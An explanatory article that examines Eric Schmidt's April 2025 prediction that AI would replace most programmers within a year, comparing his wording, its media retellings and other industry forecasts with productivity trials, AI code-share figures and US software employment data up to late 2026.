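# Eric Schmidt's April 2025 prediction that AI would replace most programmers within a year

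## What Schmidt said on 10 April 2025

On 10 April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a summit in Washington, D.C., that artificial intelligence would replace the "vast majority of programmers" within one year. He also predicted that AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics within the same year. These were the first two in a series of forecasts that ended with machines more intelligent than all people combined by about 2031. News outlets in the United States, Britain and Russia reported the remarks, and several changed their content. The one-year deadline fell on 10 April 2026, so readers can now compare the first two forecasts with events.

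### The speaker and the summit

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and stayed on as executive chairman until 2017. He led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal advisory body, from 2018 to 2021 (Goldman, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*). In 2021 he cofounded a non-profit to continue its work, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which aims to keep the United States ahead in AI by bringing together officials, soldiers and technology companies. He chairs SCSP and is its main funder.

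The AI+ Biotechnology Summit was an SCSP event on the overlap between the two fields. Schmidt was also interested in biotechnology policy and, according to his website, joined the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, in 2023. His session at the summit was a conversation of about 47 minutes, mostly about biotechnology. The forecasts about programmers, mathematicians and superintelligence take up only a few minutes. SCSP put the video on YouTube and reissued the conversation as a podcast on 16 April. In the blurb for *Episode 75* (2025), SCSP advertised a discussion of the rapid progress of AI, its effect on various industries, and the consequences of underfunding science while other countries compete, but did not mention programmers.

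On 11 April, the day after the summit, Schmidt recorded a TED talk titled *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). The two appearances are easy to confuse because he also used the word "underhyped" in Washington. The quotation about programmers comes from the Washington conversation.

### The wording

Schmidt said, "We believe as an industry that in the next one year the vast majority ..." He seems to have used "AI programmers" to mean what the industry calls coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. He did not say what would count as replacement.

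Published versions differ on the time phrase. *AI could replace most programmers within the next year*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, has "in the next one year". *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, from the American outlet Straight Arrow News, has "in one year", and other transcripts have "within one year". The TASS wording is the most trustworthy because it is the clumsiest, and a transcriber tidying up speech is more likely to drop "the next" than to add it. "Within one year" probably came from the following sentence, where Schmidt used that phrase about mathematicians.

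All three versions put the deadline at 10 April 2026, though a strict reader could take "in one year" to mean at the end of the year and the other two to mean at any point before it. This difference matters less than the verb, which is "will" in every transcript.

Immediately afterwards, Schmidt said that "we also believe" AI would produce, within one year, "graduate level mathematicians" at the "tippy top of graduate math programs". He was comparing AI with outstanding doctoral students, and he expected it to match the leading professional mathematicians only later.

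### The full list of dates

After the one-year claims, Schmidt made two larger ones. The calendar dates in the table are counted from the day of the talk.

| Forecast | Schmidt's interval | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| AI programmers replace the vast majority of programmers | In the next one year | By 10 April 2026 |
| AI matches the best graduate students in mathematics | Within one year | By 10 April 2026 |
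| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Three to five years | April 2028 to April 2030 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Within six years | By April 2031 |

Schmidt used a demanding definition of AGI. He described a system as smart as "the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician", which means a single system that matches the best human in every field. Straight Arrow News defined AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Al-Sibai called it "human-level AI" in *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Both definitions set a lower bar than Schmidt's, since a machine could match an ordinary competent adult at every intellectual task and still fall far short of the best physicist.

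ASI, in Schmidt's usage, means computers "smarter than the sum of humans". This too goes beyond a common definition, that of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which requires only an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Fortune, July 2025). Schmidt repeated his own definition on LinkedIn that month, according to the same article. In April he said that reaching ASI would take an enormous amount of electrical power, a condition he attached to the ASI date but not to his claim about programmers.

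Schmidt called these timelines the San Francisco Consensus, joking that everyone who believes this is in San Francisco and "it may be in the water." By July 2025, when he spoke at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he was presenting the consensus as a thesis about the near future of every business and government. Sadki, in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, recalled that it had started as a kind of inside joke.

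In December 2025 Schmidt wrote about the idea in an essay for a collection on the economics of AI, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) launched that month. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the essay's three premises. People who lead the development of AI believe that ever-larger models will keep producing rapid progress, an idea known as scaling laws. Many of them expect superintelligence within two to five years. They also expect unprecedented benefits for humanity. Neither programmers nor the one-year deadline, then four months away, appear in these premises.

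### Whose forecast it was

Many retellings leave out the words "we believe as an industry", and many leave out the joke about San Francisco. Without them, the passage reads as Schmidt's personal prediction, but a reader who sees both could argue that he was only reporting what AI companies thought and joking about how local the belief was.

His later statements give that argument some support. Sadki reports that he said in Paris that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true". The organisers' summary, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, puts the consensus view at about three years until AI transforms the world and his own at about six. He distanced himself from the consensus more sharply at Harvard on 1 December, saying that people in San Francisco would give two years until AI begins to learn on its own, but "if you ask me, I double that to four years" (The Sociable, *I hope AI becomes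 a new religion because I benefit*, 2025). He also told the Harvard audience that "many people believe" AI mathematicians will arrive in the next year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). In April he had introduced the corresponding prediction with "we also believe", and it had covered the year ending in April 2026.

In his December essay, *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt writes that a belief isn't true just because it is widespread. He says Silicon Valley has good reason to be humble because many of its leaders, himself included, were too optimistic in the 2000s about what the internet would do to society. He adds that some leading thinkers doubt that today's language models lead to AGI at all, and that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace.

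These doubts came months after the talk and concern self-improving AI and superintelligence, not the claim about programmers. On 10 April, Schmidt showed his audience little reservation. His "we" included himself, and Straight Arrow News quotes him as saying that "in my overall view" AI is "underhyped, not overhyped". He also said of the coming changes that "we're not going to stop it". The idea was not new to him. *The Impact of AI Advancements*, Scraps from the Loft's transcript of an earlier Stanford interview, introduces him as a man who envisions AI programmers carrying out complex tasks on their own.

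The order of the passage is also evidence against reading Schmidt as only a reporter of others' views. He first stated the claims about programmers and mathematicians, as what "we believe". He made the joke later, when he had reached AGI and was naming the consensus. If the joke distances him from any forecasts, they are the ones for AGI and ASI. The most defensible reading is that he reported a belief about programmers that he attributed to his industry and held himself.

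It is less clear whether the industry did believe it. Wladawsky-Berger cites similar AGI predictions from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (three to five years) and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic (two to three). There is less evidence that others expected AI to replace most programmers by April 2026. Straight Arrow News presented Anthropic's head of security as a supporter of Schmidt's vision, but that executive had predicted AI "virtual employees" on company networks within a year, and a firm can add those without dismissing its programmers. In a 2026 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, Schmidt said that everyone in San Francisco believes in the consensus, then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway".

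### How the remark spread and changed

Most reporters skipped the biotechnology part of the talk and covered the same few minutes of forecasts. TASS ran its story on 17 April, the day after the podcast came out. The financial news site Benzinga had a Korean-language article online by 19 April, and the London business paper City AM covered the talk in the week after it. Straight Arrow News stayed closest to the original, including both the phrase "as an industry" and the San Francisco joke. Al-Sibai kept the joke and added that the six-year date for ASI might be "a Silicon Valley mirage", but left out the prediction about programmers.

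The most common change was to the strength of the claim. TASS wrote in its headline and opening sentence that AI "could" replace most programmers, then quoted Schmidt saying "will". City AM wrote in *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* that AI "would likely" do so. A reader who knows only these versions may think Schmidt hedged and judge him too leniently now that the deadline has passed.

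City AM also confused Schmidt's own views with those he attributed to the industry. It dropped "we believe as an industry" from the sentence about programmers, which made the forecast appear to be his own. It then quoted him as saying "We believed AI was under-hyped, not over-hyped", though he had given this as his personal opinion and in the present tense. The article also described recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will improve the AI that comes after it, as a process in which AI forms hypotheses and tests them in robotic laboratories. That process is automated science, a natural subject for a biotechnology summit, and doesn't necessarily involve AI improving itself.

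Coverage distorted the mathematics prediction in a different way. City AM reported that AI would surpass top human talent within the year, but Schmidt had said only that it would rank among the best graduate students. Benzinga kept the comparison with graduate students but added that AI would overtake human reason in the process. Some versions place the mathematicians "soon after" the programmers, but Schmidt gave the same deadline for both.

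After making the one-year claims, Schmidt asked, "What happens in two years?" Before answering, he said that, according to researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, computers were "now" writing around 10 to 20 percent of the code in their research programmes. Benzinga combined the question with the figure and misreported it as a forecast that AI would write 20 percent of such code by 2027. That forecast would be hard to reconcile with his prediction that AI would replace most programmers by 2026. TASS made a similar mistake, reporting that AI systems would start to improve themselves by 2027.

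Schmidt warned that people do not understand what happens when intelligence at this level is "largely free", by which he evidently meant that it would cost almost nothing. Benzinga's Korean text mistranslates "free" with a word that means unconstrained.

Schmidt's prediction is also confused with one by Amodei, who told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that AI might be producing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. People who say Schmidt predicted that AI would write nearly all code have merged the two predictions. Amodei was talking about the share of code written by AI, and he expected programmers to remain, to set the conditions that the code has to meet. Schmidt was talking about the programmers themselves. If AI wrote almost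 all code but most programmers kept their jobs, Amodei would have been right and Schmidt wrong.

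## Why he expected it, and how he and others responded

### The argument from automatic checking

Schmidt explained his reasons briefly on 10 April. Straight Arrow News quotes him as saying that AI systems work by "following the tree of choices", trying one solution after another until they solve the problem. He explained his reasons more fully in March 2026 at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He said that programming languages are small compared with human language, and that GitHub, the site where programmers share code, already holds plenty of examples. He also said that programming has a clear objective, so the only real limit is electricity.

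The clear objective matters most, because it lets a computer grade the work. A model writes many attempts at a task, and a separate program runs each one and records whether it passes the tests. Developers then train the model to produce more attempts like the successful ones, a method called reinforcement learning. Without human grading, the cycle can repeat as often as computing power allows. Programs can similarly verify every step of a mathematical proof if it is written in a formal language. After training, a coding agent can also run the tests, read the errors and try again.

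*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real bug report about a tool that splits text into sentences. The tool counted every extra punctuation mark as a new sentence, so it split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three. A developer could write a test that passes only if the tool returns one sentence, and an agent could keep changing the code until it passed. But a program that never split any text would also pass, so the developer needs more tests and has to work out which cases matter. Tests can't show whether the next person to read the fix will understand it, or whether users need the tool at all.

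Others in the field also think that automatic checks set programming apart. Willison (2026), an independent programmer who writes about AI, contrasts it with law, where nobody can automatically check an AI-written brief for invented material. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that he was very confident about tasks with verifiable results and a little less sure about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel objected that success on verifiable tasks alone might not automate software engineering, since engineers also do work that is hard to verify. Amodei replied that models were already learning skills that carry over to such work.

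Even if Amodei is right, the argument only covers what AI can do. Schmidt's forecast was about employment, so it also required employers to act within a year. Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt coding agents many months later than start-ups, because they have to get legal approval, change security permissions and reorganise work. In his published remarks from April, Schmidt gave no argument about how quickly employers would move.

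### The 10 to 20 percent figure

As evidence that the change had begun, Schmidt said that computers were writing 10 to 20 percent of the research code at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he attributes the figure to "evidence and claims" from the companies' research groups, but names no document. The figure was plausible for April 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before the coding agent Claude Code was released in February 2025. The share then climbed, and it may have been higher in research code, which includes scripts and experiments that never reach the main codebase.

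Schmidt's next sentence, "That's called recursive self improvement," was harder to defend. Recursive self-improvement means that each improved AI speeds up the next improvement. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure this, because that code might be routine scripts with no effect on the next model. Patel made a related point to Amodei about compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into machine instructions. He said that compilers in a sense write all software, so the number of lines a machine writes is a poor guide to productivity.

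The time saved can be small too. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI does a fifth of that work without taking up any human time. The whole project then takes 90 percent as long as before. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into this limit because its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

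By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, several times the share Schmidt had cited. But the company wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." Its staff still chose most of the goals. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, gave Der Spiegel (2026) a similar reason, saying that humans decide which part of the code the AI should improve. He added that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

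Others used the term "recursive self-improvement" more carefully than Schmidt. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded that AI tools helping researchers were not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously. He called them a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). The same article describes an experiment that comes closer to such a system, the Darwin Goedel Machine, from the researcher Jeff Clune and the Japanese company Sakana AI. It changes its own code to score better on a test of coding agents, but people chose the test, so it too depends on a check that somebody else supplied. Companies still disagree about how far recursive self-improvement has gone. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it saw "early signs" of it, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

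### What industry leaders had predicted

Schmidt said "we believe as an industry", but the leaders who spoke publicly that spring made different predictions. The closest was Amodei's March forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code and perhaps all of it within a year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said "I think we'll be there" about the 90 percent, but only that "we may be in a world" where AI writes everything.

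He expected the remaining programmers to specify what the software was for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure. As long as AI was bad at some of these tasks, he expected programmers to become more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" too, but gave no date.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said in January that 2025 would bring an AI agent with the skills of a good mid-level engineer. At a Meta event at the end of April, after Schmidt's talk, he guessed that AI would do "maybe half the development" within the next year, according to GeekWire. He was talking about Meta's Llama language models, and R&D World describes the half as engineering work on future versions. His guess covered a single project at a company with a strong interest in AI.

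Some leaders disagreed openly. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, rejected Amodei's forecast within days and expected AI to write 20 to 30 percent of code, according to Fore (2025) in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. Krishna thought more productive programmers would help a company win customers and offer more products. If so, better tools could leave the demand for programmers unchanged or raise it.

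Schmidt probably turned Amodei's forecast about how much code AI would write into a forecast that AI would replace programmers. Amodei's prediction was a month old, had the same twelve-month horizon, and came from one of the two companies Schmidt cited for his figure. This evidence is circumstantial, and Schmidt may have heard bolder predictions in private. But Amodei has complained about this misreading, though without naming Schmidt. He told Patel that people thought he meant companies would no longer need 90 percent of their software engineers, and that the two claims were "worlds apart".

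Amodei then listed the stages in between. AI first writes 90 percent of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90 percent of an engineer's whole job, including testing and setting up computers, and later all the tasks that engineers do today. Even then, he said, engineers could move on to new, higher-level work. He also expects demand for engineers to fall by 90 percent, but only at a later stage. Schmidt's forecast belongs near the end of this list, while Amodei's prediction for 2025 was at the very beginning.

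### Critics and working engineers

Most news outlets repeated Schmidt's forecast without testing it. Straight Arrow News quoted nobody who disagreed, and City AM opened with the prospect of AI that no longer needs human guidance and gave less attention to programmers.

Few people answered Schmidt by name, and the most notable replies were about his other claims. Ftrain's *Checking In on the Magic* recalls his earlier suggestion to Stanford students that they could tell an AI model to clone TikTok in 30 seconds, and says he "got a little too excited about AI". The political scientist Henry Farrell responded to an August 2025 New York Times article in which Schmidt and a co-author called the timing of AGI uncertain. According to Fortune (2025), Farrell saw the article as an about-face because in January he had described Schmidt as a leading voice for a Washington consensus that assumed AGI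 was close.

Critics who wanted to check a prediction usually chose Amodei's, which had a number and an earlier deadline. After six months, Joe Wilkins wrote in a Futurism article, quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?*, that Amodei's prediction had failed. But Fortune (2026) found in January that it was largely true at Anthropic itself. Neither finding is much evidence about Schmidt's claim, which concerned programmers' jobs.

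Engineers gave more detailed objections in an October 2025 NPR report, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*. It opens with the forecasts by Amodei and Zuckerberg and does not mention Schmidt. Colton Voege, a software engineer, found AI useful for small, single-use tools but saw no lasting gain in efficiency. At their worst, he said, agents got stuck in "death spirals" of failed tests. An Amazon engineer said a senior colleague had tried to rush a complicated project with AI and produced code that did not work and that nobody understood. The Amazon engineer was redoing the work largely by hand.

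Willison told NPR that AI might well write a large share of code, but that the process would need at least as many people as before. "Our job is not to type code into a computer," he said. He also estimated that the tools could make experienced programmers two to five times as productive on certain tasks. Even Boris Cherny, who ran Claude Code at Anthropic, said that an engineer should review every line.

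A few interviews cannot show what is typical, but surveys in the same report also suggested modest gains. Software engineers in Denmark estimated that AI saved them 6.5 percent of their time, the most among 11 professions. In a Google survey of software engineers in several countries, 30 percent trusted AI's answers "a little" or "not at all".

### The METR trial

In the best-known experiment on the question, Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on large, established projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had spent an average of five years on them. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal odds. It paid the developers $150 an hour and let them choose their tools when AI was allowed. Most used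 the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of early 2025.

After adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks, the researchers found that developers took 19 percent longer on average when they were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and those in machine learning had predicted 38 percent.

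METR published this result three months into Schmidt's year, and it counted against his forecast, because tools that slowed skilled developers down were unlikely to replace them soon. But the trial tested AI as an assistant, not as a substitute, in a setting where human experts had unusual advantages. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not apply to all programming and that later models might do better in the same setting.

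METR's own follow-up suggests that they did. From August 2025 it ran a larger experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February, before Schmidt's deadline:

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
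| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the estimates alone do not establish a speedup. METR also considers them unreliable because the experiment missed many of the cases in which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that it could not say by how much. The 19 percent slowdown is a finding about early 2025 and is out of date as a description of current tools.

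### What Schmidt said later

At Harvard on 1 December 2025, Schmidt contradicted his April account of recursive self-improvement. He defined it as AI "learning on its own" and said, "This is not true today," according to The Harvard Crimson. In April he had used the term for the code that computers were already writing at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that computers "are now doing self-improvement". He seems to have adopted a stricter definition, since he said at Harvard that people still had to tell the systems to learn. The change makes his April evidence much weaker.

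AI's programming impressed him just as much. He told the Harvard audience that he had watched an AI system write an entire program, according to *The end of me*, a repost of a news article. "I've been doing programming for 55 years," he said, and he found it profound to see something "start and end in front of your own life".

At the Abundance Summit in March 2026, weeks before the deadline, Schmidt said of his own skills, "There's not a thing that I could do that it cannot do." He described a programmer at a start-up who writes a specification and an evaluation function, which is a program that scores the results. The programmer starts the AI at seven in the evening and finds the finished work in the morning. Schmidt thought the same job would once have taken him six months and ten programmers at Google. The story supports his argument about automatic checking but also shows its limits,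 because a person still had to decide what to build and how to score it.

He said programmers were being forced to become directors of programming systems, and that the very best would become "more valuable, not less valuable" because humans still had to control the systems. He also said that companies would need fewer people and that AI was already affecting jobs in software, but he did not conclude that most programmers would soon lose their jobs. The April forecast could be consistent with this if he meant that programmers would stop writing code themselves and start managing AI, but "replaced by AI programmers" would be an odd way to describe people who keep their jobs.

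In May 2026, a month after the deadline, Schmidt spoke at another SCSP event, its AI expo in Washington. An AI-processed transcript, CEO Interviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), preserves the substance but may not have his exact words. He told programmers to stop coding in the old way and said he was grieving for an occupation that had been part of his identity since he was a teenager. He said programmers would now act as architects, with AI as the builder. SCSP's caption for a clip of the talk similarly described software engineering as managing the power of AI tools (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2026). Schmidt was more cautious about jobs than he had been in 2025, saying that the total number of people in software might fall, while those at the top would earn enormous returns.

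He also said that the big change in programming had begun around October 2025, the month of NPR's report and months after METR had finished its first trial. If Schmidt has the date right, the doubters may have described the tools of their time accurately, and the change started halfway through his forecast year.

By October 2026, Schmidt was discussing occupations other than programming. In an interview reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026), he guessed that a company of 10,000 people had "a couple of thousand" it did not need. The article uses the term "glue people" for employees who plan, coordinate and pass information around. Fore also reported that Schmidt owned about 1 percent of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company went public at its target valuation. He therefore stood to gain if businesses believed that AI could do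 their employees' work. This is a reason to check his forecasts against outside evidence, but it does not make them insincere.

Schmidt does not appear to have said publicly whether his one-year forecast about programmers came true. He had an opportunity at the May event, which was hosted by SCSP, as the original talk had been. The moderator asked him what young people should do if they would no longer program in the old way. He answered with the comparison to architects and did not mention the deadline.

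## Checking the claim about programmers

Schmidt never explained what he meant by "replaced", and whether his forecast was right depends on the meaning. He could have meant that most programmers would lose their jobs, that AI would write most of the code, or that AI would be able to do a programmer's whole job unaided.

Schmidt's words best support a prediction of job loss, since he expected "AI programmers" to take the place of people. A prediction about code could have given the share AI would write, as Amodei's had a month earlier. If Schmidt had meant only that AI would be able to do the work, he would more naturally have said that programmers "could be replaced." Someone could still defend the forecast in either of these weaker senses, so both need testing too.

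### Jobs at the deadline

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counted 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, two months before Schmidt's deadline. This was a record and over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

If "vast majority" means 80 percent, about 2 million of those jobs would have had to disappear for the prediction to come true. A bare majority would have meant 1.25 million. Employment was still at a record in February, so employers would have had to make nearly all the cuts in about eight weeks. By comparison, employers in all US industries announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

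Official projections start from a smaller number of developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 267,700 more software developers by 2034, a rise of 15.8 percent, in *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026). That implies about 1.7 million developers in 2024. Eighty percent of them would be almost 1.4 million, so using the smaller count doesn't change the verdict.

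Bessen, an economist at Boston University, attributes the growth to total software output rising faster than output per developer. From 2022 to 2025, output per developer, adjusted for prices, grew by 6.0 percent a year, up from 3.9 percent over the previous two decades. Total software output grew by 9.3 percent a year, so employers needed about 3 percent more developers each year. Better tools make software cheaper and let developers create new products, so customers buy more software.

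By the same arithmetic, the forecast required each remaining developer to produce about five and a half times as much as before, assuming employment fell by 80 percent in a year while output grew by 9.3 percent. Bessen cites case studies in which AI raised developers' productivity by 30 percent, 50 percent or more.

Bessen also describes how the growth could end. In the nineteenth century, machines took over most of the labour of making cloth, yet textile employment kept growing for decades because lower prices attracted so many new buyers. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, lower prices no longer increased sales much, and employment fell. The same could happen to developers if customers stopped wanting new software, or if AI could produce it with no human labour. Bessen thinks neither will happen soon, because people still have to design products and check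 that the software matches the design. He calls his recent productivity figures suggestive because they cover only three years.

### Slower growth and fewer jobs for beginners

Growth in programming jobs has still slowed. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, uses monthly survey data to look for the effect of AI on ten occupations that rely heavily on programming. Together, these occupations account for about 3.7 percent of US workers. Employment of these "coders" grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. Coder employment stopped growing in the industries with the highest proportion of coders.

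This comparison alone cannot show that AI was responsible, because the industries that employ coders may have slowed down for other reasons. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. If an industry has 100 coders and the rest of its workforce grows by 10 percent, it would need 110 coders to keep the same proportion. If it has only 104, something specific to coders probably accounts for the missing six. After this adjustment, coder employment was growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

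The method assumes that a boom or slump affects every occupation in an industry equally. It also can't identify what slowed the growth in coder jobs. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* mentions a 2022 tax change that made companies spread the cost of software development over several years, which may have discouraged hiring. The article puts the shortfall at roughly 500,000 jobs over three years, but many of the people who would have filled them probably found related work. It also wrongly describes coder employment as falling by 3 points a year, when Crane and Soto found that it was still growing. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, those jobs would equal only a quarter of the 2 million losses the forecast required, and the shortfall built up over three years in a broader group of occupations.

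Beginners have fared much worse. Stanford researchers found in payroll data that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, a result Semafor also reports in *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). This decline began more than two years before Schmidt spoke. Since the total number of developers rose over the same period, older developers must have gained more jobs than the youngest lost.

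Job advertisements show a similar divide. According to the job site Indeed's Hiring Lab, US postings for software developers rose by almost 15 percent from February 2025 to mid-2026, while postings for all occupations fell by 7 percent. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026. The recovery started from a low point, and software postings were still 27.5 percent below their level just before the pandemic. Postings measure demand for new hires rather than total employment, but companies that were replacing most of their programmers would have had little reason to advertise for more.

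### The fall in "computer programmers"

The number of Americans employed as "computer programmers" fell by 27.5 percent, a figure unrelated to the 27.5 percent from Indeed. People often cite this fall as evidence that Schmidt was right, but there are two problems with using it that way.

The fall came in the two years before the speech, so it is not evidence of what happened in the year after. It also covers only a small occupation. In US statistics, computer programmers mostly write code to other people's specifications, while software developers also design the software. Crane and Soto put computer programmers at 0.29 percent of US employment in 2022 and software developers at 1.37 percent. On those figures, a 27.5 percent fall among computer programmers equals about 5 percent of the two occupations' combined employment. Bessen adds that the title "computer programmer" has been declining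 for decades.

Schmidt said "programmers", but most people his audience would have called programmers are software developers in the official figures, so the smaller occupation, programmers, is too narrow a test of his claim. The official distinction exaggerates the difference in the work. The government's task list for software developers makes it look as though they do little coding, but Crane and Soto checked how people describe their own duties and concluded that modern developers write a lot of code.

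### Jobs since the deadline

The newest evidence, on hiring and layoffs, dates from autumn 2026 and is less encouraging for developers than the spring figures. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) reported on 10 November that demand for engineers had stalled, using data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and on US workers' job changes. The recovery that Indeed recorded may therefore have ended, but stalled demand is far from mass replacement.

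In September the computer scientist Daniel Lemire reported in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000. His employment figures stop in 2025, so they cannot show whether employment fell after the deadline.

Blumenfeld reports that technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, 16 percent more than in the same months of 2025 and more than any other industry. Cuts across all industries fell by 41 percent. The technology total covers all jobs at those companies, including sales and recruiting, not just programming.

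Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the cuts they announced in those eleven months, or 21 percent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on Challenger's figures. Even if all of these had been software developers' jobs, they would have amounted to about 6 percent of the 2.5 million jobs. But the cuts cover all occupations, and many clearly hit other workers. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm says that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI in November. The figures also depend on what employers choose to say, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people.

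Lerner, who teaches programming, writes in *Do programmers have a future?* (2026) that he has met many people, especially young ones, who have been out of work for a year or more and have applied for hundreds of jobs. He thinks AI makes a few experienced developers so productive that companies see little reason to hire juniors, and he doubts that the lost jobs at large software companies will return soon. But he expects the world to need more programmers in the long run, because organisations of every size will want custom software and somebody will have to direct the AI that writes it.

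### How much of the code AI writes

Schmidt's prediction was much more accurate if "replaced" refers to the code. Semafor reported on 24 April 2026 that AI was generating 75 percent of Google's new code. The share had been 25 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in autumn 2025, so it had almost certainly passed half by the 10 April deadline. Snap had reached 65 percent that month, and Meta was aiming for about the same share as Google by the middle of the year.

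Anthropic's share had risen even faster, passing 80 percent by May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic engineer who still had the job but had not written a line of code in five months because Claude wrote it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its engineers had likewise moved on to supervising agents.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The total exceeds 24 hours because researchers run several agents at once. But running time does not measure how much of the resulting code was useful.

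The share of code written by AI doesn't measure the work of deciding what to build and checking the result. It can also rise without people writing any less. If a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and AI adds another 3,000, AI's share is 75 percent, but the team still writes as much as before.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In June 2026 the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer used to ship in total. People would be writing less code than before only if Claude's share exceeded 87.5 percent. This rough calculation shows how AI can write a large share of the code while people still have a full workload. According to the online summary jc-aiwiki, Anthropic also warns that the eightfold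 figure overstates the productivity gain.

These companies are also unusual because they build AI or have invested heavily in it. According to Crane and Soto's figures, about a third of US coders work in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of contractors who write software for other businesses. Figures from Google and Anthropic don't measure how much of those contractors' code AI writes. By the deadline, AI was writing most new code at several leading companies, but there is no comparable figure for the software industry as a whole.

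### Whether AI can do the whole job

The best evidence on unaided work by AI comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. The company estimated how often, without human intervention, its agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person.

In March 2026, just before the deadline, agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13 percent of those taking four to eight. By October they completed 46 percent of the shorter tasks and 35 percent of the longer ones. Progress was fast, but the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in both groups.

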